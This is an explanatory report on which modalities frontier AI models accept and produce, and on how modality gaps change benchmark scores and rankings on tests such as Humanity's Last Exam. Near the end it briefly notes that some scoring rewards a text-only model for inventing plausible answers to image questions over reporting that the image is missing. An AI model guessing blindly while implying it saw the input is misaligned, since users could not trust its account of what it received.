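# Which Modalities Frontier AI Models Support, and How That Affects Comparing Them

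## What is a modality, and when does a model support one?

A modality is a kind of data that an artificial intelligence model takes in or produces, such as text, images, audio or video. The large language models behind assistants like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini began by taking in and producing only text. Developers have since added other modalities in different orders, so two leading models released in the same month may not accept the same types of files. A model's modality coverage is the set of input and output modalities it supports. A text-only model accepts only text as input.

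A model's input and output modalities need separate entries. OpenAI's developer page for its 2026 model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists text as both input and output, images as input only, and audio and video as unsupported. The model can answer a question about a photograph but cannot itself return one. Models commonly accept more modalities than they can return. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Meta researchers Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) tested five models marketed as multimodal, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ever returned a file of its own in a modality other than text.

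### How pictures, sound and video become tokens

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The rest of the network operates only on vectors, and these don't have to come from text. If a component called an encoder can turn a picture into vectors of the same length, the model can process the picture and text together in one sequence.

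Software first shrinks an image if it exceeds a size limit, then cuts it into a grid of square patches, which the encoder converts into vectors. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels becomes a grid of 32 × 32 patches, each 32 pixels on a side. Multiplying the 1,024 patches by 1.2 gives 1,229 tokens. The model doesn't receive any detail lost in shrinking, so two models that both "support images" may receive rather different versions of the same picture.

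Sound goes through a similar reduction. For its Gemini models, Google compresses a recording to 16 kilobits per second, merges the channels into one, and represents each second as 32 tokens, or 1,920 per minute. A stereo recording can reveal whether a siren came from the left or the right, but merging the channels removes that information before it reaches the model.

Video is too large to treat this way in full. A typical clip runs at around 30 frames per second, and Gemini's higher resolution setting uses 258 tokens a frame, so one second of pictures would take 7,740 tokens. A context window of a million tokens (the most that such a model can take in at once) would be full in a little over two minutes. Google instead samples one frame per second by default. Each second then takes 258 tokens for the frame and 32 for the sound, or about 300 with timestamps and other metadata, so an hour of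 video fits. A lower resolution setting uses 66 tokens a frame, or about 100 per second in total, which extends the limit to three hours. Sampling leaves out whatever the video shows between those frames. Google warns that fast action may lose detail, and the answer to a question about a card trick could easily depend on a half-second of footage that the model never received.

The soundtrack also takes up room. For one group of Gemini models, Google Cloud's *Video understanding* gives a maximum video length of about 45 minutes with audio and about an hour without. Evaluators also choose which parts of a video to give a model. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025) groups its video tests by what the models received: pictures alone, pictures with sound, or either of these with subtitles. On Video-MME, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.3 without subtitles and 86.9 with them. The team also compared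 its models with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by giving them the same prompts and video frames. An evaluator can do that with any model that accepts several images, even if it doesn't accept video files.

A model can now choose which parts of a video to load instead of relying on fixed sampling. *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini* (Doshi and Lučić, 2026) describes a mode in which the model calls an internal tool to load the stretches it needs, as frames, audio or a transcript, and can raise the frame rate where something moves quickly. Doshi and Lučić report up to 88% fewer tokens and up to 7% better accuracy. Because the input depends partly on the model's choices, the model may load different frames for two questions about the same film.

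### Native support, pipelines and tools

A model supports a modality natively when it processes or produces that modality itself, without a separate model or tool converting it. An encoder of the kind just described counts as part of the model because it passes on vectors rather than a description in words.

A voice assistant can instead be built as a pipeline, which is a chain of separate systems. A transcriber turns the user's speech into text, a language model reads the text and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, a guide for developers, includes sample code for this arrangement with GPT-6.2 Astra as the language model. The user can have a spoken conversation even if the language model is text-only.

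A user might notice that a transcription pipeline responds only to words. Google says Gemini models can recognize non-speech sounds, such as birdsong and sirens, and emotion in speech. A plain transcript omits both, so a language model that receives only the transcript cannot distinguish a sincere "that's just great" from a furious one. But a pipeline lets a developer store the transcript, check it against a policy before any reply goes out, or replace one stage without changing the others.

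OpenAI also offers the Realtime API, in which one model interprets the audio, decides what to do and answers in speech, so it natively supports audio as both input and output. A newer product, GPT-Live, is harder to classify. Its live model can listen and speak at the same time but hands reasoning and tool use to a separate backend, which may be another company's model. A poor answer from GPT-Live may therefore be due to a model that never received the audio.

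Native systems also have internal parts, so they can look like pipelines on a diagram. The Decoder's *Qwen3.5-Omni learned to write code from spoken instructions and video* describes how Alibaba's model feeds pictures and sound through two encoders into a "thinker" that produces text, while a "talker" produces the speech. But the talker receives the thinker's internal states, whereas a pipeline's synthesiser gets only the finished sentence.

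Tool use is a looser connection, in which the language model decides when to call an outside program. OpenAI says its mainline models generate images this way, by calling an image tool that selects a specialised GPT Image model. Tools can change results substantially. In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues gave three models simple tools for generating images, audio and video, and the models produced 71% of the expected outputs. Without the tools, models in the main experiment produced about a quarter. The two experiments used partly different models, and the researchers do not present them as a comparison of models, but much of a gap this large is due to the tools.

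Evaluators define "native" differently. Under their strict standard, Patel and colleagues count a modality only if the model returns a file of that type. Under their default, lenient standard, they also count a link to an existing YouTube video, because it may be just what the user wanted. They list GPT-5.4 as producing images natively because images came back with its answers. If those images came through the kind of tool call that OpenAI describes, someone with a stricter definition would call that tool use.

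### The model, the API and the app

"Does Gemini take video?" can have more than one answer, because the name covers a model, an application programming interface (API) and a consumer app, and each can support modalities that the others do not. The model is the trained network. The API is the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to the model and gets answers back. The consumer app is a finished product built around one or more models, often with transcribers, search and image generators attached.

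The modalities a developer can use may depend on the API. OpenAI describes its Responses API as taking text and images and returning text. For audio chat, a developer has to use a different interface, Chat Completions, with an audio-capable model such as gpt-audio. An app can also get a feature later than the API. Google released its agentic video mode to developers on 1 September 2026, while Doshi and Lučić promised it to Gemini app users "soon". Support can also depend on which company hosts the model. Anthropic's *PDF support* lists three ways to send a PDF to its Claude models, but some cloud platforms that offer Claude accept only one.

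A person who talks to an app and hears a reply can't tell from that whether the underlying model accepts audio. For comparing test scores, the modalities supported by the API usually matter most, because evaluators mostly send their questions through it. Patel and colleagues, for example, ran four of their five models through the developers' APIs and hosted the fifth, Meta's downloadable Llama 4 Maverick, themselves.

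### Documents and drawings made of code

PDFs don't fit this scheme well, because a PDF may hold text, photographs, tables and charts, and a developer can give it to a model as extracted text, as images of the pages, or as both. Anthropic's system converts every page into an image and supplies the page's text alongside it. Google also processes each page as an image, using 258 tokens, and adds any text embedded in the file. Its usage reports now count those tokens as image tokens, whereas reports for some earlier models had a separate category for documents.

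A text-only model can still work with a document if someone extracts the text first. Extraction may lose very little from a contract, but it may omit the main finding of a financial report if that finding is in a chart. The same loss can occur with models that accept images. Google's models interpret visual layout only in PDFs and receive other file types as plain text, without charts or formatting. Patel and colleagues treat "document" as a fifth modality beside text, image, audio and video. They marked several models as partly supporting it because a model might accept .pdf and .txt files but not .docx. A claim that a model supports documents is therefore of little use unless it specifies the file type and the method of conversion.

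A similar question arises for outputs when a model writes code that draws. A text-output model asked for a bar chart may write a short program that draws the chart when run. *Gemini 2.5* describes a model turning a video lesson into an animation by writing code for p5.js, a drawing library for web browsers. The model's output was text, and a browser drew the animation. It makes sense to record this as text output plus a tool, since a model that can plot sales figures this way may be unable to produce a realistic photograph. The distinction hardly matters to someone who only wants the chart, which is one reason evaluators sometimes count the finished file as the model's output.

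### Benchmarks, indices and harnesses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. An index is a single number that combines a model's results on several benchmarks, usually as a weighted average. Despite its name, the Modality Maturity Index is a benchmark in this sense, because it is a set of 893 prompts with its own scoring.

A harness is the software that presents a benchmark's tasks to a model, gives the model any tools it may use and collects its answers. It can change a task's modality without changing the task's name. In 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, set Gemini 2.5 Pro to play the video game *Pokémon Blue*. The model had trouble reading the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so Zhang's harness took the necessary information from the game's memory and passed it on as text. The model finished the game in 813 hours on a first run, during which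 Zhang kept adjusting the harness, and in 406.5 hours on a second run, with the harness left unchanged. These results are good evidence of long-range planning but much weaker evidence about vision, and a rival model playing from the screen alone would have faced a harder game.

Two scores are comparable when a difference between them reflects the ability being measured and not a difference in the tests. Using the same questions is not enough to ensure this. For voice systems, OpenAI advises developers to keep the caller, model configuration, tools and connection constant when they compare changes. It also advises them to separate runs in which the evaluation itself failed from valid runs in which the system failed the task.

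Gaps in modality coverage make that last separation difficult. Suppose a test shows a bar chart and asks which year had the highest sales. If a model does not accept images, its developer's API may reject the question, or the harness may drop the chart and send only the text, leaving the model to guess. Patel and colleagues score a rejected prompt as zero because they regard being unable to accept a modality as a deficiency in its own right. They publish the rate of these failures next to the scores, and it ranged from 8% of prompts for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Gemini 2.5*, Google's team gave DeepSeek R1, a text-only model, no score on MMMU, a test built on images, and noted that the model had no multimodal support.

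If a model cannot process images, a zero on a chart question is a fair score when testing whether the product can handle charts. It is a poor measure of reasoning, since the model may have answered wrongly only because it never received the chart.

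## Which modalities do the leading models accept and produce?

A company's flagship is the model it sells for the hardest work. In late 2026, the flagships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all accept text and images and reply in text, and Google's also accepts video. Speech, music, images and video mostly come from other models, which the same companies sell under similar names. For example, Google has a Gemini model that makes videos, but Gemini 4 Argon can't make them.

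### What the flagships and open-weight models support

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with text and image input and text output. Amazon's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page for its cloud customers, lists the same modalities. According to OpenAI's list of supported API endpoints (the addresses to which developers send particular kinds of request), Astra does not work with the endpoints for live speech, transcription, speech generation, image generation or video. It can still call OpenAI's image tool to generate pictures.

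GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November, probably has the same coverage. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the improvements as better slides, spreadsheets, documents and code at lower prices. None of these requires a new modality, since a model with a code interpreter can write a spreadsheet file. In OpenAI's guide to voice agents, a transcriber also converts speech to text before GPT-6.2 Astra receives it. This is only weak evidence that the model can't accept audio, because some developers prefer a separate transcriber even when a model can.

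Anthropic's Claude models accept images, and the company's PDF system depends on this. When Patel and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, it returned only text. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which also cover other companies' models, announce Claude Fable 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.7 without listing their modalities. A weaker source, the AI model reseller APIYI, lists Grok with OpenAI's GPT models as accepting images but not video files.

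Google Cloud lists text and images among the inputs for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and for three Muse models from Meta. Gemma 4 is Google's family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, all of them accept text and images, and three of the smaller ones also accept audio.

The table shows which modalities each model supports, according to developers, hosts and other sources as of late November 2026. "Not listed" means that the source lists the model's inputs but not its outputs.

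| Model | Input | Output | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Text, image | Text | OpenAI, model released 8 September 2026 |
| Claude models (Anthropic) | Text, image, PDF | Text | Anthropic's PDF guide; Patel and colleagues' test of Opus 4.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Text, image, video | Text | Google Cloud, 13 October 2026, for video |
| Grok (xAI) | Text, image | Not listed | APIYI, a reseller |
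| Muse Wonder, Ember and Spark 1.3 (Meta) | Text, image | Not listed | Google Cloud, 9 November 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Text, image | Not listed | Google Cloud, 14 October 2026 |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Text, image | Text | Google DeepMind, model released April 2026 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 12B (Google) | Text, image, audio | Text | Google DeepMind |
| Qwen3.5-Omni (Alibaba) | Text, image, audio, video | Text, speech | The Decoder |
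| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash (Google) | Text, image, video | Text, video with sound | Google Cloud, 5 November 2026 |

Every model in the table accepts images. This is a recent change for DeepSeek, whose R1 model accepted only text in 2025. But text-only models are still in use. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, has charts on its page *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* that can separate them from models with multimodal inputs.

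Video and audio input are less common. Three of the ten models in the table accept video, and two of those are Google's. Only Qwen3.5-Omni and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, which their developers designed around sound and video, return anything besides text.

A more capable model can support fewer modalities than a less capable one. In the Gemma family, the small models accept audio, but the 31-billion-parameter model does not. This may be because small models can run on a phone, where speech is a natural way to enter a request. Ranking the family by number of modalities would put the largest model last.

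### How developers divide modalities among sister models

OpenAI and Google each sell a set of related models that together cover nearly every modality. For most of the Google models, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, publishes a model card, a short document on how it designed and evaluated the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists a separate card, with its own date, for each of Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Nano Banana 2.1 (for images) and Gemini 3.8 Audio. The audio card covers four models, two for live conversation and two that read text aloud.

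OpenAI similarly uses separate models for different modalities. ARY News' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* describes GPT-Realtime-2 for spoken conversation, a second model for translation, and GPT-Realtime-Whisper for live transcription. The GPT Image models generate images, including those Astra requests through its tool.

| Task | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning and coding tasks | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
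| Live spoken conversation | GPT-Realtime-2 | Gemini 3.8 Live |
| Speech to text | GPT-Realtime-Whisper | Gemini 3.5 Transcribe |
| Speech translation | GPT-Realtime-Translate | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate |
| Text to speech | A separate speech endpoint | Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS |
| Images | GPT Image | Nano Banana 2.1 |
| Video | A separate video endpoint | Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, Veo |

Google also has a music model, Lyria 3.5, which takes text and images and returns stereo sound.

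One likely reason for the split is speed. Google recommends Gemini 3.8 Live for dialogue "without reasoning delays", and offers a second version, Extended Thinking, that reasons in the background while the conversation continues. Argon has nearly the opposite purpose. *From coding to cyber defence* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it can generate hundreds of thousands of tokens on a single task, which would take longer than most people would wait during a conversation.

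Separate models also let a company update one modality at a time. Between late August and early November 2026, Google released new models for transcription, music, live speech, text-to-speech, images and video, each on a different day. Only one new flagship appeared in that period.

OpenAI also divides work among models that accept the same broad type of input. Its *Using GPT-6* recommends the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra for visual reasoning, such as matching product photographs to catalogue entries or comparing technical drawings. Astra accepts images too, so a table of modalities can't show that one model in a family is aimed at visual work and another at the hardest reasoning.

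The main consequence for comparing test scores is that a family name can refer to several networks. If "Gemini" scores well on a coding test, a spoken conversation test and an image generation test, the results may come from three different models (Argon, Gemini 3.8 Live and Nano Banana, respectively), and it may be that no single model has all three abilities. A developer could connect the three in a pipeline, but it would lose information between stages.

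Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, a specialised model for controlling robots, has a wider range of documented inputs than several flagship models. It accepts text, images, video and audio, and one version receives sound and video as a live stream. The range is wide because a robot needs to follow what is happening around it.

### Models that combine several modalities

OpenAI's flagship used to cover more modalities than it does now. In May 2024 the company introduced GPT-4o (the "o" stands for "omni"). KVIA's *OpenAI launches GPTo, improving ChatGPT's text, visual and audio capabilities* (2024), an Associated Press story that misprints the model's name, reports OpenAI's statement that the model could reason across text, audio and video in real time. In the demonstration, the chatbot added emotion to its voice on request. The current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, is far better at difficult work but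 supports neither audio nor video.

Alibaba has kept the combined approach in Qwen3.5-Omni, which accepts text, images, audio and video and produces text or speech. It has the widest coverage in the table above, but it doesn't produce images or video.

Google uses the word "omni" differently again. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* uses the slogan "Create anything from anything" for Gemini Omni, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes only a step towards such models, "starting with video". Version 1.2 produces text and video with matching sound. The May model card lists audio among the inputs, while Google Cloud's November note on version 1.2 lists only text, images and video. Google may have removed audio input or left it out of the note.

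These three "omni" models therefore have three different sets of inputs and outputs, so an evaluator can't rely on the label to tell whether a model can take a particular test.

### The conflicting records on Gemini 4 Argon

Artificial Analysis lists Argon as taking text and images and returning text, but Google describes it as also taking video. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports Google's statement that Argon can watch and understand long videos, and 24 Kanal's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that it scored 91.7% on LVBench, a test of long-video understanding. Google engineer Rao (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics*, describes Argon reconstructing scenes for a simulator from robot camera feeds and people's first-person videos.

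This evidence doesn't quite prove that Argon accepts video files, because Google's staff could have split each video into still images before sending it. In that case, Artificial Analysis would be right about the inputs. The API documentation is better evidence of what Argon accepts.

Google states in its video guide that "All Gemini models can process video data". The guide appears to predate Argon, since the newest model it names is Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Google Cloud's entry for 13 October, the day of Argon's general release, lists agentic video understanding as a feature Argon supports. In this mode, the model chooses which parts of a video to load. Developers can therefore send Argon a video through the API, so the Artificial Analysis entry is incomplete.

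Timing may explain part of the difference. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", and Kumari reports that Google first gave access to trusted cyber defenders and testers. Artificial Analysis's page dates the model to September and lists no output speed, which suggests Artificial Analysis wrote it before most developers could use the model. But 24 Kanal published the LVBench score during the same restricted period, so there was already public evidence that Argon handled video.

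The company may also have recorded only the modalities that matter to its own tests. The version of its Intelligence Index on that page combines ten evaluations, and the page describes none of them as a test of video. Argon's score of 53 would be the same whether or not the entry mentioned video. But because of the omission, someone using the page to choose models for a video benchmark would leave out a model with a leading score.

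Argon probably accepts separate audio files, though the October note doesn't mention them. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists audio files among the inputs of an earlier flagship, and Argon's video mode can load a soundtrack.

Gemini's response includes a count of input tokens for each modality, APIYI points out, so an evaluator can check directly whether the model received a video. If the count has no entry for video, the model didn't receive the video, even if the documentation lists video as supported. APIYI's ten-second test clip produced 660 video tokens and a few text tokens. The video tokens equal ten frames at 66 tokens each, the rate for Google's lower resolution setting. The count included no tokens for sound, so the clip was presumably silent.

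As with Argon, records conflict for Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists the model's inputs as text, documents and images. NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, adds video in three file formats. Both could be correct if NVIDIA's software splits a video into frames and passes them to the model as images. Video support would then come from the product built around the model. APIYI recommends that customers who want to ask GPT or Grok about a video split it into frames too.

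Records also go out of date while a model stays the same, so every entry in a support table should have a date. Google announced in May 2026 that its image model Gemini 3.1 Flash Image could take a video as input. In September, TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks changes to developer documentation, recorded that the model's own page had added video to its list of supported inputs.

### Limits on length, number and size

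Models that list video as an input can accept very different amounts of it. Google's general models can take up to three hours, while Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* gives a maximum of ten seconds per video and three videos per prompt for Omni Flash. Omni Flash takes clips to edit or extend, so ten seconds may be enough for that purpose, but it is too short for answering questions about the plot of a film.

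Its output is also short. Version 1.2 can generate or edit videos of up to 15 seconds, but is limited to 10 seconds when it extends an existing video or fills in the motion between two pictures. A benchmark that required a one-minute film would need several generations and some editing, so the scores would partly depend on how well someone designed that process.

A model must accept more than one file to answer a question that compares two recordings. Google's models have accepted up to ten videos per request since Gemini 2.5, while earlier ones accepted only one. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page lists a limit of 3,000 images per prompt. At 258 tokens each, the rate for a PDF page, 3,000 images would fill about three quarters of the context window.

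Some published limits are impossible to reach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's published limits allow 3,000 documents of up to 3,000 pages each, or nine million pages, but at 258 tokens a page, its context window holds about 4,000 pages. For long documents, the context window restricts what the model can read at once far more than the maximum number of files does.

The maximum file size depends on how a developer sends the file. The same Gemini 2.5 Pro page lists a limit of 7 megabytes for an image sent directly and 30 megabytes for one in Google's cloud storage. Videos can be up to 20 gigabytes for paying users who upload the file first, and up to 2 gigabytes for others. Google raised the limit for files sent inside a request from 20 to 100 megabytes in January 2026, but its video guide still contains both figures. A harness that follows the older limit may shrink a file unnecessarily, giving the model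 a lower-quality picture.

With fixed sampling, a developer can change Google's default of one frame per second or select a section of the video by its start and end times. Google does not offer these controls in agentic mode. Fixed sampling therefore suits an evaluator who wants every model to receive the same frames, though agentic mode may better show how well the product works on a long recording.

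A model's input limit restricts how much video a user can send as individual frames. GPT-6 Astra accepts at most 922,000 input tokens. If it counts images as in OpenAI's published example, a frame of 1024 × 1024 pixels takes 1,229 tokens, so about 750 frames fit, or twelve and a half minutes of video at one frame per second. Shrinking each frame to 512 × 512 pixels reduces it to about 307 tokens and extends the limit to about 50 minutes, but makes any small text in the video harder to read.

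Price can limit an evaluation before the context window does. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for prompts above 272,000 tokens. A single question about those 750 large frames would cost about $18 for input alone. At Argon's introductory price of $2 per million tokens, and Google's high-resolution rate of about 300 tokens per second of video, the same twelve and a half minutes would cost about 45 cents. The two inputs aren't equivalent, because the frames sent to Astra would contain more detail. But a benchmark with a thousand such questions would cost about $18,000 on Astra and $450 on Argon. A small research group might therefore shorten the videos or lower the resolution for Astra alone.

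Audio models support only some languages. GPT-Realtime-Translate accepts speech in more than 70 languages but produces it in 13, so it can translate speech into speech for only some language pairs. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe covers more than 85 languages but returns text. A model can score low on a speech benchmark because it doesn't support the language, just as a text-only model can score low on a picture test because it doesn't accept images.

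Document support has also changed within a single generation. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, all released in November 2026, accept Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files directly. Google Cloud's October entry for Gemini 4 Argon doesn't list these formats. An evaluator with spreadsheets could send the original files to Neon but might have to convert them for Argon.

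## What happens to a score when a model cannot read part of the test?

An evaluator testing a text-only model on a test that includes pictures has four main options: leave the model out, score all the models on only the questions they can all read, count the picture questions as wrong, or send the text of those questions without the pictures. The choice can change a score by ten points or more and can reverse the ranking of two models.

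Evaluators have treated text-only models in different ways on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test on behalf of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)*, nearly 1,000 subject experts wrote the questions, competing for a $500,000 prize pool. Several leading models failed about 13,000 of the more than 70,000 submissions, and those questions went on to human reviewers. Each question has a definite answer, and another language model checks responses against it.

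An early public version of the test had 2,700 questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors and questions that a web search could easily answer. *Nature* published this version as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). It has 2,158 questions that are text only and 342 (13.7%) that come with an image, such as a diagram.

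HLE-Diamond is a newer selection of 1,000 questions, which the organisers cleaned and refined with help from researchers. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions. Of the 1,000 questions, 272 (27.2%) come with images, about twice the share in the original.

### Leaving the model out

Scale AI excluded models that cannot accept images from its main HLE leaderboard in early 2025. Google's team likewise gave DeepSeek R1 no score on MMMU. Under this rule, a score measures how well a model does on the complete test as written.

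The main advantage is that every number on the leaderboard means the same thing. The evaluator doesn't have to invent a result for questions a model never received, and readers don't have to look for a footnote before they compare two rows.

A leaderboard that leaves models out may leave out some of the best ones. This seems to have happened with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Scale AI's second HLE leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, ranks text-only and image-capable models together on the text questions. The top two scores on the main leaderboard were 18.81% and 9.15%. On the text-only leaderboard, scores of 13.97% and 11.1% came between the leader and the rest. The five models named on both leaderboards scored nearly the same on each, with differences of at most 0.31 points, so the two extra scores probably belong to models that the main leaderboard excluded. Someone who read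 only the main leaderboard would have missed a model that had apparently reached 14% on most of the same questions.

The main leaderboard also omitted DeepSeek R1, which scored 8.57% on the text questions. Scale AI ranks one model above another only if their margins of error don't overlap, so R1 tied for fourth with six other models. R1 was therefore about as good at these questions as several image-capable models on the main leaderboard.

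Excluding models that cannot read part of a test matters less for image tests now that nearly all leading models accept images. In late 2026, the same rule would still exclude most of them from a video test.

### Scoring only the common subset

The common subset is the set of questions that every compared model can read in full. For HLE, this is the 2,158 text questions, which Artificial Analysis used for its original HLE evaluation, even for models that accept images. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an HLE score of 37% for MiniMax-M3, an image-capable model from the Shanghai developer MiniMax. That score covers only text questions, so it does not measure the model's vision. Artificial Analysis separately reported a score of about 80% on the picture test MMMU-Pro.

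A common-subset score shows which model does best on questions given entirely as text. Every model receives the same words, so differences in scores are more likely to come from knowledge or reasoning. People comparing models for legal research or mathematics usually want this information.

Dropping the image questions makes a score slightly less precise. For a model that gets 60% right, the margin of error rises from about 1.9 points on all 2,500 HLE questions to 2.1 points on the text questions alone. On HLE-Diamond, it rises from about 3.0 to 3.6 points.

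The subset gives no credit for being able to use images, so a model that reads circuit diagrams perfectly could get the same score as one that cannot accept them at all. The model that can read the least of the test also determines what the others are tested on. Adding one text-only model to a comparison on HLE-Diamond removes 272 questions for every model, and on a test made mostly of pictures, it could leave too few questions to be useful.

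Dropping questions can also change the balance of subjects. EvalScope, an evaluation harness, lists HLE as 41% mathematics, 11% biology and medicine, and 7% chemistry. If images are rarer in the mathematics questions than in the chemistry ones, the text subset gives mathematics even more weight relative to chemistry than the full set does. A model that is good at mathematics could then rank higher on the text subset, even if every model in the comparison accepts images.

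Readers can't tell from the name "HLE" alone whether an evaluator included the image questions. EvalScope includes them unless the user switches them off, which its documentation recommends for text-only models. Hazy Research, a group at Stanford University, distributes a library that loads only the text questions unless the user asks for the rest. If two people ran "HLE" on the same image-capable model, one with each tool's default settings, they would give it different tests.

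### When one table mixes different questions

Using the common subset makes scores comparable only if the evaluator scores every model on it. Problems arise when a text-only model's score on 2,158 questions appears in the same column as other models' scores on all 2,500.

A developer can cause this by publishing a text-only score with the restriction in a footnote that later reports omit. The French news article *Le nouveau modèle IA M3.1 Flash de la société chinoise MiniMax* gives MiniMax's newer M3.1 Flash a score of 43.4% on HLE without tools, but does not give the number of questions. The model accepts images, so the score could cover either the full set or only the text questions. If it covers only the text questions, the full-set score could be anywhere from 37.5%, if the model got every image question wrong, to 51.1%, if it got them all right. Neither extreme is likely, but even a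 moderate difference could move the model a few places in a table of close scores. It is also unclear how much of the 6.4-point gap between this score and M3's 37% reflects a better model.

Scale Labs' current leaderboard may contain a mixed entry of this kind. Scale Labs states that it runs every listed model on all 2,500 public questions, which makes each question worth 0.04 percentage points. But one model has a score of 24.37%, which is not a multiple of 0.04. That score matches 526 correct answers out of 2,158. The listed margin of error, 1.81 points, also fits 2,158 questions, whereas 2,500 would give about 1.68. The most likely explanation is that this model answered only the text questions. If the image questions were counted as wrong, its score would be 21.0% and it would drop from 17th to 19th. Another entry, at 46.50%, also seems to come from fewer than 2,500 questions, though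 not from 2,158, so there may be other reasons for incomplete runs.

Some evaluators deliberately score each model on whatever it supports. *Aligned Machine* (Li, Groos and Bent, 2026) tested 12 embedding models, which turn words or pictures into vectors whose similarity can be measured. It asked people which of two pairs' items were more alike, then checked how often each model's similarity scores led to the same choice. Seven text-only models were tested on pairs of words, and five multimodal models on pairs of words, pairs of images and mixed pairs.

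The text-only models agreed with people 57% to 69% of the time, and the multimodal models 52% to 57%. The multimodal models also had to compare images, which raised their averages, because all five did best on pairs of images and worst on pairs of words. On word pairs, some agreed with people less than half the time. If Li and colleagues had used only the word pairs for every model, the multimodal models would have fallen further behind. Averaging over different questions can therefore make a gap look smaller or larger than it is, and readers need the results for each modality to tell which.

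### Counting unreadable questions as wrong

An evaluator can keep every question and give a model zero for those it cannot read. Patel and colleagues did this with prompts that a model's API rejected. The score is then the share of all questions that a user could get the model to answer correctly, whatever the reason for the failures.

This is often what a buyer needs to know, and the rule requires no judgement about how well the model might have done.

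The rule also prevents a model from raising its average by failing to accept difficult inputs. Artificial Analysis applies a limited version of the rule to such failures on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents. Each model attempts 100 tasks five times, and Artificial Analysis divides by all 500 attempts, counting errors and inputs that permanently fail as zero. Suppose a model fails to take in 100 of the 500 inputs and answers 240 of the remaining 400 correctly. Its score is 60% if the evaluator counts only completed attempts, but 48% if all attempts count. The failed inputs may well be the longest documents, which are probably among the hardest, so 60% would overstate the model's ability.

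But the score is misleading as a measure of reasoning, because a text-only model cannot score above 86.3% on HLE or 72.8% on HLE-Diamond, however well it reasons. These maximums differ only because the tests' organisers included different proportions of questions with images.

Giving a text-only model zero on image questions without asking them can also understate its ability. An image may only repeat or illustrate information in the text, in which case the model could answer the question properly.

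### Sending whatever text remains

For HLE-Diamond, Artificial Analysis sends each image question to every model. Models that accept images receive the text followed by the image, while text-only models receive just the text. It grades both kinds of model on all 1,000 questions and counts the result towards its overall index. The score therefore measures how many questions a model can answer using the parts of the test it can receive.

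Artificial Analysis had previously used only HLE's text questions, so this was a large change for text-only models. Artificial Analysis warns in its methodology that scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. Someone who missed the warning might think a text-only model's score fell because the model had become worse or the new questions were much harder, when it fell mainly because over a quarter of the questions now came with images.

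The rule is practical because every model gets a result and the evaluator doesn't have to decide which images are essential. A text-only model gets credit for any question it can answer from the text. The rule especially suits documents, where a model that can't read images may lose only part of the information. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives every model the full extracted text of each page and adds page images for models that accept them, so a text-only model still receives much of what it needs.

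A question about a diagram is different, because the text may only tell the model to identify the structure shown. The model then has to practise blind answering, which means answering a question about an image, sound or video without receiving it. It may guess correctly from the wording, from general knowledge of what such questions tend to ask, or by chance. About a quarter of the original HLE questions are multiple choice, which makes lucky guesses more likely. (How often blind answers are correct in practice is a separate question, with its own experiments.)

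A text-only model's score therefore combines how well it answers questions it received in full with how well it guesses when part of a question is missing. An image-capable model's score comes entirely from questions it received in full.

The scoring also favours guessing over reporting that an image is missing. HLE-Diamond prompts models for an answer and a confidence score, but only the answer affects accuracy. A text-only model that reports that it has no image gets no points, while one that invents a plausible molecule gets credit if it happens to be right. Artificial Analysis scores another of its tests, AA-Omniscience, differently: it subtracts points for wrong answers and neither adds nor subtracts points for abstentions. If it scored HLE-Diamond that way, a model that declined to answer the image questions could do better than one that guessed.

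### How the image share can reverse a ranking

A simple formula shows how much these choices matter. If q is the share of questions that have images, then:

score = (1 − q) × text accuracy + q × accuracy on image questions

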